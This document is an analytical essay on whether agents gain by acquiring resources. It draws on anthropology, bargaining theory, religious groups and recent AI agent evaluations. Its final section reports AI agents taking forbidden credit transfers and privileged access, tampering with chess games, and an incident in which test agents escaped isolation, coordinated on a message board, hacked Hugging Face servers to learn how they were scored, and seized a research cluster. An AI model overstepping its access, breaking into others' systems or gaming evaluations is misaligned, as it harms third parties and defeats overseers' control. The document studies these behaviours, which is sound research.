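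Sahlins relied mainly on two sets of observations. Richard Lee recorded the work of Ju/'hoansi foragers in the Kalahari for four weeks in 1964 and found that adults needed about fifteen hours a week to get their food. Researchers in Arnhem Land, in northern Australia, found that people there spent four or five hours a day on food.

Later work undermined the claim that foragers work little. Lee's figure left out cooking, housework and making tools, and when he included them the total rose to more than forty hours a week. The Arnhem Land study covered a few small groups for a couple of weeks at most, and some of the people normally lived at a mission and had agreed to live off the land for the study. Critics also pointed out that Ju/'hoansi adults were thin and lost weight in the lean season, and that many of their children died, so some of what Sahlins took for contentment may have been hunger.

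In 2019 Rahul Bhui, Maciej Chudek and Joseph Henrich compared time records from eight small-scale societies with figures from industrialised countries. Including housework, they estimated that men work about 45 hours a week where people produce mainly for themselves and about 55 where people work entirely for the market. They estimated that women work nearly 55 hours in both settings. So Sahlins's contrast may be partly true for men, but the gap is far smaller than his figures implied.

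It is harder to measure whether foragers want little, because they have reasons not to accumulate things even if they would like more. Sahlins himself noted that people who frequently move camp have to carry whatever they own, which makes a second cooking pot a burden. Many foragers also expect a successful hunter to share his meat, so he gains little by hunting more.

Later changes suggest that such reasons mattered. During the 1970s many Ju/'hoansi settled down, kept goats and began storing goods in their huts. Unlike people who choose poverty for its own sake, they took more once they could keep it. Their earlier restraint is good evidence that the worth-the-cost claim can fail for a whole way of life, but not that human wants are naturally small.

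### Why most people don't rob banks

Thorstad refuses to rob a bank because of his scruples, not because he has all the money he wants or fears prison. He admits that he sometimes bends those scruples, but he wouldn't abandon them even for a very large gain.

The usual reply is that an arbitrary agent may have none of the restraints people have. People get full and tired, most of them dislike hurting others, and they risk injury or prison if they take too much. Bostrom points out that even an evolved alien would probably share some of these traits, since evolved creatures tend to care about food, injury and sometimes reputation. An artificial mind needn't care about any of them. His examples include an AI that wants only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

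Scruples and satiation can also support each other. Suppose robbing a bank would lower an agent's utility by 1,000 units because of the harm it does. If money can never add more than 100 units, the agent won't rob a bank, however much money it holds. But if each extra million dollars adds another unit, the agent will rob a bank that holds just over a billion dollars. A person who wants a comfortable life is like the agent in the first case, and an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible could be like the agent in the second, even if it disliked harming people just as much.

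Thorstad calls the second pattern "rapid swamping", because the agent's other goals swamp its concern about disempowering people. He contrasts it with the case where an agent gives this harm far too little weight to begin with. He accepts that AI systems may have somewhat faulty goals, but thinks nobody has shown that the faults will be as large as in either case.

He also rejects the assumption that an AI's goals will be arbitrary. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that he describes as far from the best, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Then he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that systems trained on human writing can learn human scruples, but a model's answer in a conversation is weak evidence of what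 a much more capable system would do.

The reply to Thorstad therefore shows that other agents won't necessarily share human restraint. It doesn't show that an AI will lack it, so the reply's defenders sometimes claim too much for it. Bostrom allows that designers might build a superintelligence with human values, and that a mind copied from a human brain might inherit human motives. He denies only that intelligence would produce such values by itself.

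### Firms and states

Firms and states are a useful comparison because they have no appetites and don't get tired. A company can hire more people when its staff run out of hours, so the limit that made the woman in the example stop working doesn't apply to it. Many large companies keep expanding long after their founders have more money than they could spend. Competition encourages this, since a company that doesn't grow may lose customers to one that does. Similarly, taxi drivers who responded little to higher earnings tended to leave the trade.

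But most firms stay small. Erik Hurst and Benjamin Pugsley found in 2011 that few owners of small American businesses wanted their businesses to grow much, and that many had started them for reasons such as being their own boss. Similarly, in the American lottery study, an extra $100,000 of wealth made employed winners about 14% more likely to start a business that earned $15,000 a year or less, but no more likely to start one that earned more.

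Large companies also stop expanding when it no longer pays. The British economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that a firm grows until doing one more task itself costs as much as paying someone outside to do it. A company with money left over can return it to its shareholders, who often invest it in other companies. The owners then keep acquiring resources even though the first company has stopped.

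Growth doesn't always serve a firm's official goal either. The economist Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that managers often expand a company beyond the size that is best for its shareholders, because a larger company gives managers more power and usually more pay. Some corporate growth therefore reflects what managers want and is weak evidence that the extra resources helped the company.

The evidence from states is also mixed. Nearly all governments want their economies to grow, but few now try to conquer their neighbours. Russia sold Alaska to the United States in 1867, partly because it would have been hard to defend. Britain gave up most of its empire in the decades after 1945, while its people became richer. Land is only one resource, and a government may do better by trading for what it needs than by ruling the place that produces it.

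Scholars of international relations disagree about how much power a state should want. John Mearsheimer argues that great powers try to get as much as they can, because they can never be sure what their rivals intend. Kenneth Waltz thought they should usually settle for enough to be secure, because a state that grows too strong frightens others into joining forces against it. Both arguments depend on rivals, and Bostrom's singleton has none, so we can't tell from the history of states whether it would keep expanding.

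## Groups that gain by giving resources up

Waltz's point about states that frighten others by growing too strong applies to other agents too. Rivals change their plans when they see what an agent has, so even a free resource can leave its owner worse off. This challenges the free-resource claim, which most of the evidence from wars and windfalls did not contradict.

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the American economist Thomas Schelling explained why giving up resources can help a bargainer. He wrote that money, physical strength and military power are "by no means universal advantages" and often have the opposite effect. In a short memoir, *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993), he recalled that the idea came to him in graduate school while he was reading reviews of a book on game theory.

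### The burned bridge

Suppose army A holds a position with a bridge behind it, and army B must decide whether to attack. If B stays away, A keeps the position and gets 2, while B gets 0. If B attacks and A retreats over the bridge, B gets 2 and A gets 0. If they fight, each gets −1.

While the bridge stands, A would rather retreat and get 0 than fight and get −1. B can work this out, so it attacks, and A ends up with 0. Now suppose A burns the bridge while B watches. A can no longer retreat, so an attack would mean a fight, and B would get −1 instead of the 0 it gets by staying away. B therefore stays away, and A gets 2 instead of 0 because it destroyed a useful bridge that it could have kept without effort.

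This works only if B knows that the bridge is gone.

| The bridge | What B believes | What happens | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | Standing | B attacks and A retreats | 0 | 2 |
| Burned | Burned | B stays away | 2 | 0 |
| Burned | Standing | B attacks and they fight | −1 | −1 |
| Standing | Burned | B stays away | 2 | 0 |

If A burns the bridge in secret, it does worse than if it had left the bridge alone. B doesn't have to be certain that the bridge is gone to stay away, though. If B thinks the bridge is gone with probability q, it expects 2(1 − q) − q = 2 − 3q from attacking, so it stays away if q is above two-thirds.

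The last row of the table shows that A would do just as well by bluffing, and A would still have a way out if B attacked anyway. But bluffing convincingly is hard. Schelling points out that it is easier to prove something true than something false, so the best way to convince B that A can't retreat may be to burn the bridge. A also has to act first. If B's soldiers have already set out with orders that nobody can recall, burning the bridge only guarantees a fight.

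Unlike the monk who wants to own nothing, A has an ordinary goal. Almost any army that wanted to keep the position, whatever its reason, would do better without the bridge, so this case counts against the claim even with the qualifier "almost any goal".

### Poorer negotiators

A buyer can also gain by putting his own money at risk. In one of Schelling's examples, a man wants a house that is worth $20,000 to him. If the seller knows this, he can hold out for nearly that much. So the buyer makes a binding bet with somebody else that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, so he would rather walk away. If the seller prefers $16,000 to keeping the house, he has to accept it.

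The buyer has given up only the freedom to pay more, and he may get it back. The seller could pay the other party to the bet a small sum to cancel it. That person would probably agree, because he gets nothing if the house sells for $16,000.

Some negotiators make themselves poorer on purpose. A government department may spend its annual budget early so that its request for more money becomes too urgent to refuse. Schelling calls this "coercive deficiency", a term he takes from Arthur Smithies. For a while, the department has less money than a thriftier one would, but it may end the year having spent more, and it would do better still if it had a secret reserve.

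A bank clerk who can't open the safe is in a similar position. Robbers gain nothing by threatening him if they know that a time lock controls the door. But if they don't know, he is in more danger than a clerk who can hand over the money.

### Why strict churches are strong

Many religious groups forbid their members things that do no obvious harm, such as coffee, fashionable clothes or friendships with outsiders. In *Sacrifice and Stigma*, the economist Laurence Iannaccone (1992) tried to explain the success of such groups without assuming that believers are irrational or have special motives. He treats a religion as a club whose members benefit from one another's participation. A congregation that sings loudly and looks after its sick is worth more to everyone in it. But it also attracts free riders, who enjoy what the others provide and contribute little.

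Suppose 50 devout people each give a church ten hours a week and 50 casual members each give two. Each member gets a benefit equal to the average number of hours, which is 6. The church then bans something harmless. The devout lose 3 from the ban, but the casual members, who do more outside the church, lose 9. If they can get 2 by leaving, they leave. The average rises to 10, so the devout now get 10 − 3 = 7, which is more than the 6 they got before, even though the ban itself only harms them.

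The ban works because it bothers the casual members more than the devout. If it took only 3 from the casual members as well, they would stay for a net benefit of 3, and the devout would also drop from 6 to 3. Critics of such theories therefore ask why free riders don't put up with the sacrifice and then exploit everyone else. *Estimated costs and benefits of participation in an extreme ritual in Mauritius* (2025) describes one answer, suggested by the anthropologist Richard Sosis, which is that committed members think the sacrifice is smaller than outsiders do.

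Iannaccone argued in a later paper, *Why Strict Churches Are Strong* (1994), that membership fees work less well as a filter than bans, even though the church could keep the money. Fees drive away poor people, who may have the most time to give, and let rich people pay instead of taking part. Bans also leave the remaining members with fewer other things to do, so they spend more time on the church.

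Money attracted opportunists to some of the rebel movements that Weinstein studied, whereas a strict church puts them off. In *Advertising cooperative phenotype through costly signals facilitates collective action* (2022), Lang, Chvaja and colleagues looked for this effect in an experiment with 372 Czech students. The students chose whether to play a game about contributing to a common fund in a group that wasted money or in one that didn't. They concluded that signals like this waste help people act together. This counts against the free-resource claim only if the waste brings in more than it uses up, and more cooperation alone doesn't establish that.

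### Communes that demanded sacrifices

Nineteenth-century America had many communes, whose members shared work and often property. Anyone could benefit from the shared work while doing little of it, so free riding was a constant danger. Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, used historical records to compare how long 83 of these communes lasted with how many demands each made of its members. These demands included giving up meat, alcohol or tobacco, fasting, limiting possessions, and avoiding outsiders.

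The religious communes made more than twice as many demands as the secular ones, and they lasted longer. Religious communes that demanded more also tended to survive longer, but among secular communes the number of demands made no clear difference. A simple version of the theory doesn't predict this, because a free rider should dislike giving up tobacco in either kind of commune. Perhaps people accept a sacrifice more readily if they think God requires it. Or perhaps a disappointing harvest gives members of religious communes less reason to leave, because their rewards can be promised in the afterlife.

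The study can't show that the sacrifices kept the communes going. A commune that lasted for decades had longer to invent rules and left more records for historians to find. Strict rules may also have been a sign of strong belief that would have held the members together anyway. *Explaining costly religious practices* (2022) reviews a rival to the idea that sacrifices screen out free riders, which is that people who make sacrifices for a belief persuade others to share it. The review also covers experiments in kibbutzim, communal settlements in Israel. Members of religious kibbutzim who went to synagogue more often cooperated more in a game about sharing money, and so did members of secular kibbutzim who ate together more often. Eating together requires little sacrifice, so time spent together may matter more than giving things up.

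Evidence from later communes gives the theory less support. *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2006) followed 454 modern American communes from 1995 to 2000. About 86% of the religious ones survived, compared with 78% of the others, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after accounting for age, size, land and several other features. Religion may still have helped a little, since estimated survival was still higher for religious communes and only 233 communes had complete enough records for this analysis. Joining fees and shared incomes also made no clear difference. The data didn't include bans on food, drink or dress, so the study doesn't test the demands that Sosis and Bressler counted.

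Owning land, a physical resource, was associated with survival. Communes that owned their land had about two and a half times the odds of surviving as those that didn't. Bader and colleagues suggest this is because a landlord can sell the land or raise the rent, though owning land may also just be a sign of healthy finances.

When new members signed their farms over to a commune, the commune gained the land they gave up, so its success is no evidence that groups gain by having less. Bans on coffee or tobacco are a better test because nobody receives what the members give up. But even these bans may give the commune more hours of work and save the members money.

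### Vows of poverty

Catholic monks, nuns and friars vow to live in poverty, but the vow doesn't always make the group poor. The sixth-century Rule of Saint Benedict forbids a monk to own even a book or a pen, yet many medieval monasteries held large estates. Francis of Assisi, who founded the Franciscan order in the early thirteenth century, wanted his friars to own nothing, even as a group. For several decades popes legally owned the friars' houses and books so that the friars could use them without owning them. Pope John XXII largely ended this arrangement in 1322.

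The friars still needed food, shelter and time to pray, all of which are physical resources or depend on them. They gave up ownership and the control over resources that comes with it.

Suppose a friar finds a gold coin in his cell and nobody will ever know. If he keeps his vow only because people give more to friars who look poor, he can use the coin, because his poverty, like the burned bridge, helps him only by changing how others act. If he wants to live as he believes Christ lived, having less is part of his final goal, and owning the coin defeats that goal even in secret.

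A friar may also fear that money would distract him. In that case, poverty is a means of guarding against what he might do later. If he could trust himself to ignore the money, he would lose nothing by keeping it. Schelling later applied his ideas about commitment to this kind of problem.

### What remains of the free-resource claim

A defender of the claim can reply that the formal argument doesn't cover the bridge. The theorem that extra options never hurt is true, but it assumes that the agent's surroundings stay the same. B is part of A's surroundings, and the bridge changes what B does as well as giving A a way to run. Without the bridge, A's plan to fight if attacked is worth 2, because B stays away. With the bridge, the same plan is worth −1, because B expects A to run and so attacks.

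A defender of the claim can also say that each group gave up one resource for another that it valued more. A gave up its bridge and kept its position, which is a piece of land. The government department got a larger budget, and the strict church got more of its members' time. On this view, none of them is an agent with no use for resources.

This second reply is reasonable as long as the thing gained is a physical resource, and not something like peace of mind or holiness.

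Under the first reply, the claim can still be false of some agents. We can test it by holding everyone else's behaviour fixed and asking whether the resource would make the agent worse off. A second bridge that B never discovers can't hurt A, and a secret reserve can't hurt the department, but the coin does hurt the friar who wants to own nothing.

But the claim then covers less than people usually think. It fits Bostrom's singleton, which has no rivals. When rivals can see an agent receive resources, the benefit depends on how they respond, and a theorem about options can't predict that. The Taliban's opium income was no secret, and it still seems to have helped them fight, so rivals' reactions don't always cancel the benefit.

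Being given a resource is a problem mainly for agents that can't convincingly get rid of it. If A can burn bridges in full view of B before B decides, giving A another bridge does no harm, because A can burn that one too. Schelling thought it remarkable that neither people nor nations have a simple, universal way to bind themselves. A rich family, for example, can give away its fortune but may struggle to convince a kidnapper that nothing is left.

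## AI agents whose tasks more resources would help

Armies, lottery winners and friars are only indirect evidence, because Omohundro and Bostrom were writing about AI. Researchers can now test AI agents, which are language models (the programs behind chatbots) connected to tools that let them run commands on a computer. They can give an agent a task, put extra resources within its reach and see whether it takes them. Unlike Bostrom's singleton, these agents have rivals and work under the control of people who can switch them off. Their behaviour is therefore better evidence about the worth-the-cost claim than about what a superintelligence would do with the cosmos.

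### Five hundred credits short

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven computing tasks of the kind an office might give a remote assistant. In one, a team is running out of cloud computing credits, and its customers will soon get slower service. The agent can scale down the team's services or ask for an extension. It could also take credits from another team, but the rules forbid this without the finance department's approval. In a second task, the agent has to submit a job to shared processors before a deadline, and it could use a more privileged account than the one it was given. Other tasks offer shortcuts such as disabling the controls that will shut a machine down.

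Each model did each task three times in each of eight versions, which makes 1,680 runs. Agents took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. The table gives the rates for six of the versions, with 210 runs in each.

| Version of the task | Runs in which the agent took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 1.9% |
| The same, but success is described as critical | 1.9% |
| Rules about the shortcut vague, official route open | 6.7% |
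| Shortcut allowed and useful | 8.1% |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 17.6% |

When the rules allowed the shortcut, agents took it far more often if it would help with the task than if it wouldn't. They still ignored a useful, permitted shortcut more than nine times out of ten, but they had almost nothing to gain from it, since they completed the task in 98.9% of runs when the official route was open.

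When the official route was blocked, the shortcut was usually the only way to succeed, but in more than four out of five runs the agents did not take it. An agent that cared only about finishing the task would have taken it every time. This is the gap Thorstad described between what is useful to an agent and what the agent pursues. Here, the likely reason is that the models also care about following rules, or at least behave as if they do.

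In two runs of the cloud-credit task, the agent had scaled down services and asked for an extension, but the team was still 500 credits short. GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, moved exactly 500 credits from the other team and wrote that the finance department could sort it out later. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. GLM-5.1 broke a rule to get resources, but it didn't take extra credits to cover another rise in the bills. It behaved more like a satisficer than like Bostrom's paperclip agent, although one run can't show that it always would.

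The overall rate was 5.1%, but it varied widely by model and task. Two of Google's Gemini models account for 57 of the 86 cases, while GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 took no shortcuts in 168 runs each. Three of the seven tasks account for 73 cases. Only one of those three, the cloud-credit task, is about acquiring something, so the overall rate doesn't measure how often models acquire resources. The task with the privileged account produced few cases, even though an AI system might seem most likely to want computing power.

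Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also reran the two Gemini models on the three tasks with the most shortcuts, with the official route blocked, to see how easily they could change the result. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs, but in only 4 of 18 after a reminder to report problems instead of breaking the rules. Stating the specific rule in the instructions also reduced the number to 4, as did giving the agent an accepted way to report that it was stuck. With that reporting option, 14 of the 18 runs ended in such a report. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that some agents take what they shouldn't because they have no acceptable way to fail. Nine of the twelve shortcuts that remained across the three modified versions were transfers of credits.

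### Taking more than the task needs

An agent that takes 500 credits to cover a shortfall of 500 is only doing its job badly, but an agent that collects more resources than its job requires is more worrying. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) counted only this excess. Seven models were each put in charge of a Linux computer and given tasks such as configuring a service or finding the process using the most computing power. An agent asked to create a read-only account for an auditor, for instance, did not need to give itself wider powers at the same time.

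An AI judge flagged 51 of 2,800 tasks for what Azarm and colleagues call power-seeking, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of those decisions. After correction for the judge's mistakes, the rate ranged from zero to 5.56% depending on the model. Resource acquisition, which includes hoarding and unnecessary data collection, averaged 0.87% before correction. Unauthorised changes to the computer's set-up were more common, at 2.38%. To check that the judge could recognise power-seeking, the researchers also told one model to acquire privileges and expand its role, and the judge flagged all 40 of those runs.

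Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, but it probably wasn't seeking power. It could see the names of its future tasks and sometimes started on them without waiting for instructions, guessing what they involved. Azarm and colleagues think its rate would have been lower if they had counted such confusions separately.

These agents therefore took nothing extra in the great majority of tasks. It is less clear what this shows, because an agent has no reason to take what won't help it. Azarm and colleagues chose tasks in which extra power looked advantageous, but each task allowed at most 25 turns, and a run contained only ten tasks. A backdoor into a computer is of little use to an agent that will soon finish with that computer. Azarm and colleagues say the tasks may have been too short for agents to start seeking extra power, and they would like to see tests lasting days or weeks.

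Longer tasks may produce more of this behaviour. The judge flagged 8.7% of runs that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. The difference remained when the researchers compared runs of the same task, so it isn't just because some tasks are both long and tempting. But a struggling agent has more time to get confused as well as more reason to look for help. Grok 4 Fast, from xAI, gave up on hard tasks after four or five turns, and its corrected rate was zero. It also completed no more than 43% of its tasks in any version of the test, so that rate may be due more to a lack of persistence than to good behaviour.

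Some versions added a threat that the agent would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. This made survival, as well as success, a reason to seek power, but the judge flagged only 1% of tasks when the threat was the only change, compared with 2% without it. Claude Opus 4.6 did respond to the threat by going back to repair tasks it had failed earlier, and it openly wrote that it was trying to get above the threshold.

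### What training does

These two experiments tested finished models, so they don't show where the behaviour comes from. One possible source is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. If resources help with almost any goal, rewarding a model for results might teach it to seek resources. In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), Yufei He and colleagues examined whether language models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely than others to pursue instrumental goals.

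InstrumentalEval tests AI models on 76 tasks in six groups: evading shutdown, hacking computers, running copies of themselves, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing to share their developers' aims, and deception. None of the groups is specifically about acquiring resources, though hacking and copying could both bring in computing power. The test also scores what a model writes rather than what it does, and a model gains no resources by writing about copying itself to another computer.

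In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) used the same 76 tasks to follow OLMo-3-7B-Think through its training. This is a fairly small model whose developers released copies saved during training. The training began with worked examples, moved on to comparisons between better and worse answers, and ended with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as maths and coding. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each reply showed instrumental reasoning.

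| Point in training | Replies judged instrumental |
|---|---|
| After worked examples | 25.0% |
| After comparisons | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Finished model | 11.8% |

The rate nearly doubled between the worked examples and step 200, though most of the rise came before reinforcement learning began. It then fell to less than half its starting level. Reinforcement learning can therefore appear to raise or lower the rate, depending on whether the model is tested at step 200 or after training is finished. In a larger model from the same family, the rate also fell overall, from 35.5% after the worked examples to 22.4% in the finished model.

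The exact percentages aren't reliable. With 76 tasks, a single reply moves the rate by 1.3 points. When a second AI judge marked the same replies, it agreed with the first on 69% of them on average, but on only 55% at step 200, where the rate peaked. Alparslan and colleagues also limited replies to 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. If the model learned to reason at greater length during training, the limit may have cut off some later replies before they reached anything the judge would count, making the fall look steeper than it was.

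Even if the fall is real, it may not extend to other kinds of training. Hacking a computer doesn't help a model solve an equation, so training on equations does little to reinforce hacking. Training on long tasks, where an agent can explore a real computer and raise its score by cheating, might have a different effect.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was training and testing agents on such tasks in the summer of 2026. In July it was measuring how well several models could break into software. Each agent had to exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve hidden data, called a flag, as proof. The agents were supposed to work alone and without the internet. Some of them found ways to communicate and get online, and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

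The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. They found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of these used an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR took no payment, but OpenAI could redact the report. There was also so much material that the investigators had AI agents do much of the reading, and they describe those agents as often unreliable.

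OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents acquired login credentials, control of several of Hugging Face's servers and a limited amount of private data. The agents also took over a computing environment that a customer of another company had rented. Control of other people's computers counts as a physical resource because it provides computing power.

They don't seem to have wanted the computers for their own sake, or even mainly for processing power. In late July Fortune (2026) reported that they had been looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI still describes looking up solutions online as a primary cause of the incident. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. This is consistent with what happened within hours of setting up the message board, when they worked out how to produce the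 flag for any of their tasks but held back because they believed the scorer would also check how they had got it.

Information of this kind isn't a physical resource and is closer to better thinking, another of the usual convergent goals. The need for it is also satisfied sooner. Once an agent knows how a test is scored, it doesn't need to find out again, whereas an agent that wants computing power can nearly always use more.

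The break-in didn't help with the assigned task. OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent had obtained its flag, so the flags the agents could already produce would have passed. According to OpenAI, the further days of work didn't improve the score. Like the agent that has made its thirty-two paperclips and keeps checking them, these agents had what they needed but went on acquiring more because they doubted that what they had would count. Unlike the paperclip agent's doubt, which is tiny and impossible to remove, theirs was large and mistaken, and a correct description of the scorer might have ended it.

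There is also little sign that the agents stopped of their own accord. Activity fell on 12 July, when many runs ended at once for reasons METR couldn't establish. The attack had also revealed little about the scorer by then, which may have made it less attractive. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Agents then turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained control of a research cluster before OpenAI started shutting down the runs on 19 July. They believed they hadn't yet passed the test, so their persistence doesn't show whether they would have stopped after succeeding.

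It is hard to say how many agents had the same opportunity and took nothing. Of 533 agents active on the message board around the time of the attack, more than 90% joined in. A few refused, and OpenAI quotes one that called the attack clearly unethical. Most of the tens of thousands of agents never used the board, and nobody has reported how many of them noticed it and stayed away.

Need seems to have mattered as much as opportunity. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents that looked for other people's resources were mostly those whose official route was blocked, as in the cloud-credit task.

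### Early confirmation or a by-product of training

The incident looks a lot like what Omohundro predicted. Nobody told the agents to collect credentials or break into a company. They had different programs to attack, yet hundreds of them settled on access and information as things that would help them all. OpenAI reports that some stopped thinking about their own tasks and pursued whatever might be useful to the group. There is also a modest counterpart to Omohundro's chess robot, which breaks into other computers to play better chess. In 2025 Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues told AI agents to beat a chess program. Azarm and colleagues recount that some agents that were losing tampered with the game or disabled their opponent. These agents acquired nothing outside the game, so this is evidence of cheating more than of resource-seeking.

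The other explanation is that OpenAI had unintentionally trained its agents to behave this way. One of the training runs behind the main model rewarded agents that cheated by searching for hidden files or probing the systems around them, and this cheating became more common as the run went on. OpenAI thinks the habit of sending unauthorised messages grew out of training in which agents were supposed to work together. It also blames tasks that offered no safe way to give up. The agents ran without the safeguards in customers' versions. In a later test, ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could make a model over a hundred times less likely to compromise the infrastructure.

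A defender of Omohundro can accept all of this. Omohundro said the drives would appear unless somebody counteracted them, and ChatGPT's instructions may be counteracting them. The training explanation is also compatible with his. Probing earned rewards because it worked, and if something works on many different tasks, training will strengthen it whether or not the model understands why. Instrumental convergence could then arise as a habit, without any agent reasoning that its goal requires resources. Developers could weaken such a habit by fixing the tests that reward it, but an agent that can work out the value of resources for itself might find another way to get them.

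Neither explanation easily accounts for the agents that put the group first. METR describes agents that ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances of passing, so that others could learn from the result. An agent whose only goal was to pass its own test wouldn't do this. Some had little to lose, because they had almost used up their budgets or believed they were already disqualified, and other agents recruited them for that reason. But METR also found a general inclination to help peers, and an agent with that inclination has a goal besides its own score.

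The incident has a more basic weakness as evidence of convergence. Convergence is about agents with different final goals, but nearly all of these 1,200 agents were pursuing the same one, a pass from the same scorer, so they amount to roughly 1,200 observations of one goal. *Instrumental Choices* provides better evidence because it uses seven different tasks and compares useful shortcuts with useless ones, but it acknowledges that this doesn't establish convergence across final goals either. A more direct test would give the same model many unrelated goals, including some that are easy to finish, leave the same spare resources within reach each time, and record how often the model took them and when it stopped.
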